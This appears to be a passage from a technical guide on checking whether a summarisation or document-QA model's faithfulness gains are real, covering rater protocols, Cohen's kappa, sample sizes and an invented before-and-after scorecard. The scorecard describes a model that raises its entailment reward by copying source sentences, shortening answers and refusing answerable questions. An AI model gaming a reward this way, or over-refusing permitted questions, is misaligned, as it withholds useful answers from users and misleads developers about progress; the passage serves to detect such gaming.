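Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* ranks language models by how often they hallucinate when summarising. According to Vectara, each model summarises the same unpublished articles, and a summary counts as a hallucination if HHEM scores it below 0.5. The leaderboard also lists how often each model answers and how long its summaries are, which helps to expose refusals and very short summaries. However, it is not an independent test of a policy trained with FSPO or FaithRL, because HHEM also supplied the reward.

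### What to ask raters

Human ratings are the best protection against mistakes that all the checkers share. For example, Roit and colleagues' classifier accepted small added details that their raters rejected.

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) describes a procedure that works well for this. Three raters judged each sentence, with the rest of the summary visible so they could tell what "he" or "they" referred to. They first decided whether the article supported the sentence. If it did not, they chose the type of error, such as a wrong action, a wrong person or thing, a wrong time or place, a false causal link, or information missing from the article. In a pilot, raters scored whole summaries on a scale, but they agreed less and the scores did not show where the errors were.

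Raters had to score above 85% on a qualification test, and the researchers mixed artificial errors into the task to check that raters were paying attention. An evaluation of a trained policy should also ask raters whether each answer as a whole responds to the request, whether it omits anything important, and which of the two models' answers they prefer. Raters should not know which model wrote which answer.

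Raw agreement can be misleading when most sentences are supported. If two raters each mark 10% of sentences as unsupported at random, they will agree on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 91% of sentences and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is only moderate. A report should therefore give kappa as well as raw agreement, and compare the majority verdict with an expert's on a subset. Pagnoni and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.58 among their three raters, using a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa between the majority and an expert was 0.86, so the combined verdict was reliable even though individual raters were inconsistent.

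### How many sentences to rate

Suppose a developer hopes to detect a fall in unsupported sentences from 10% to 7%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of independent sentences needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Here that gives 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0651) / 0.0009, or about 1,350 sentences per model. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference.

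| Unsupported before (%) | Unsupported after (%) | Sentences per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 430 |
| 10 | 7 | 1,350 |
| 10 | 9 | 13,500 |
| 4.7 | 2.9 | 1,770 |

The last row is Qwen3.5-9B's average improvement with ASC. With three raters per sentence, rating 1,350 sentences from each of the two models takes 8,100 judgements. That is a lot of work, but Pagnoni and colleagues collected nearly twice as many.

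Sentences from the same answer are not independent, because one misreading of the document may cause several errors. If each answer contributes m sentences and the correlation between their labels is ρ, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many sentences. With five sentences per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, which raises the total to about 1,890 sentences from 378 answers. Rating one sentence per answer avoids the correction, but raters must then read 1,350 documents for each model. Extra raters for the same sentence make its label more accurate but do not count as extra sentences.

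Rating errors also increase the number of sentences needed. If the final labels mark 85% of unsupported sentences and 5% of supported ones as unsupported, the true rates of 10% and 7% will appear as 13.0% and 10.6%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 2,830 independent sentences per model, more than twice the original number.

If both models answer the same prompts, a paired analysis can reduce the number of prompts needed, because a difficult document tends to affect both models. The developer can calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the prompts, keeping all the sentences for each prompt together.

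### An invented scorecard

The scorecard below is an invented example of a model that answers questions from supplied documents, before and after training on an entailment reward. The developer set the limits in advance, and the sample was large enough for the fall in unsupported sentences to be statistically significant. The measurements of sentences, words and details exclude refusals.

| Measurement | Before | After | Limit | Result |
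|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.84 | 0.95 | Not used | None |
| Unsupported sentences, human raters (%) | 10 | 7 | At least 2 points lower | Pass |
| Unsupported sentences, held-out judge (%) | 12 | 9 | At least 2 points lower | Pass |
| Unsupported authored sentences, human raters (%) | 12 | 12 | At least 2 points lower | Fail |
| Supported sentences per answer | 7.2 | 4.7 | At most 10% lower | Fail |
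| Copied sentences (%) | 20 | 50 | At most 3 points higher | Fail |
| Words per answer | 160 | 98 | At most 15% lower | Fail |
| Numbers and dates per answer | 3.1 | 1.4 | At most 10% lower | Fail |
| Refusals, answerable questions (%) | 4 | 13 | At most 3 points higher | Fail |
| Refusals, unanswerable questions (%) | 60 | 70 | No lower | Pass |
| Key facts covered (%) | 52 | 41 | At most 2 points lower | Fail |
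| Preference for the new answers, ties as half (%) | – | 38 | At least 50 | Fail |

The developer should reject this model, even though its reward rose and both the raters and the held-out judge found fewer unsupported sentences. The whole improvement came from copying. Raters rejected 2% of copied sentences and 12% of those the model wrote itself, both before and after training, so raising the copied share from 20% to 50% lowered the overall rate from 10% to 7%.

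The average answer also shrank from eight sentences to five, losing more than five supported sentences for each unsupported one. Refusals rose almost as much on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones, so the model had barely improved at telling them apart. Training for longer on the same reward would probably make these problems worse. The developer should go back to the starting model and change the reward so that the model no longer earns a higher reward by copying or by refusing answerable questions.
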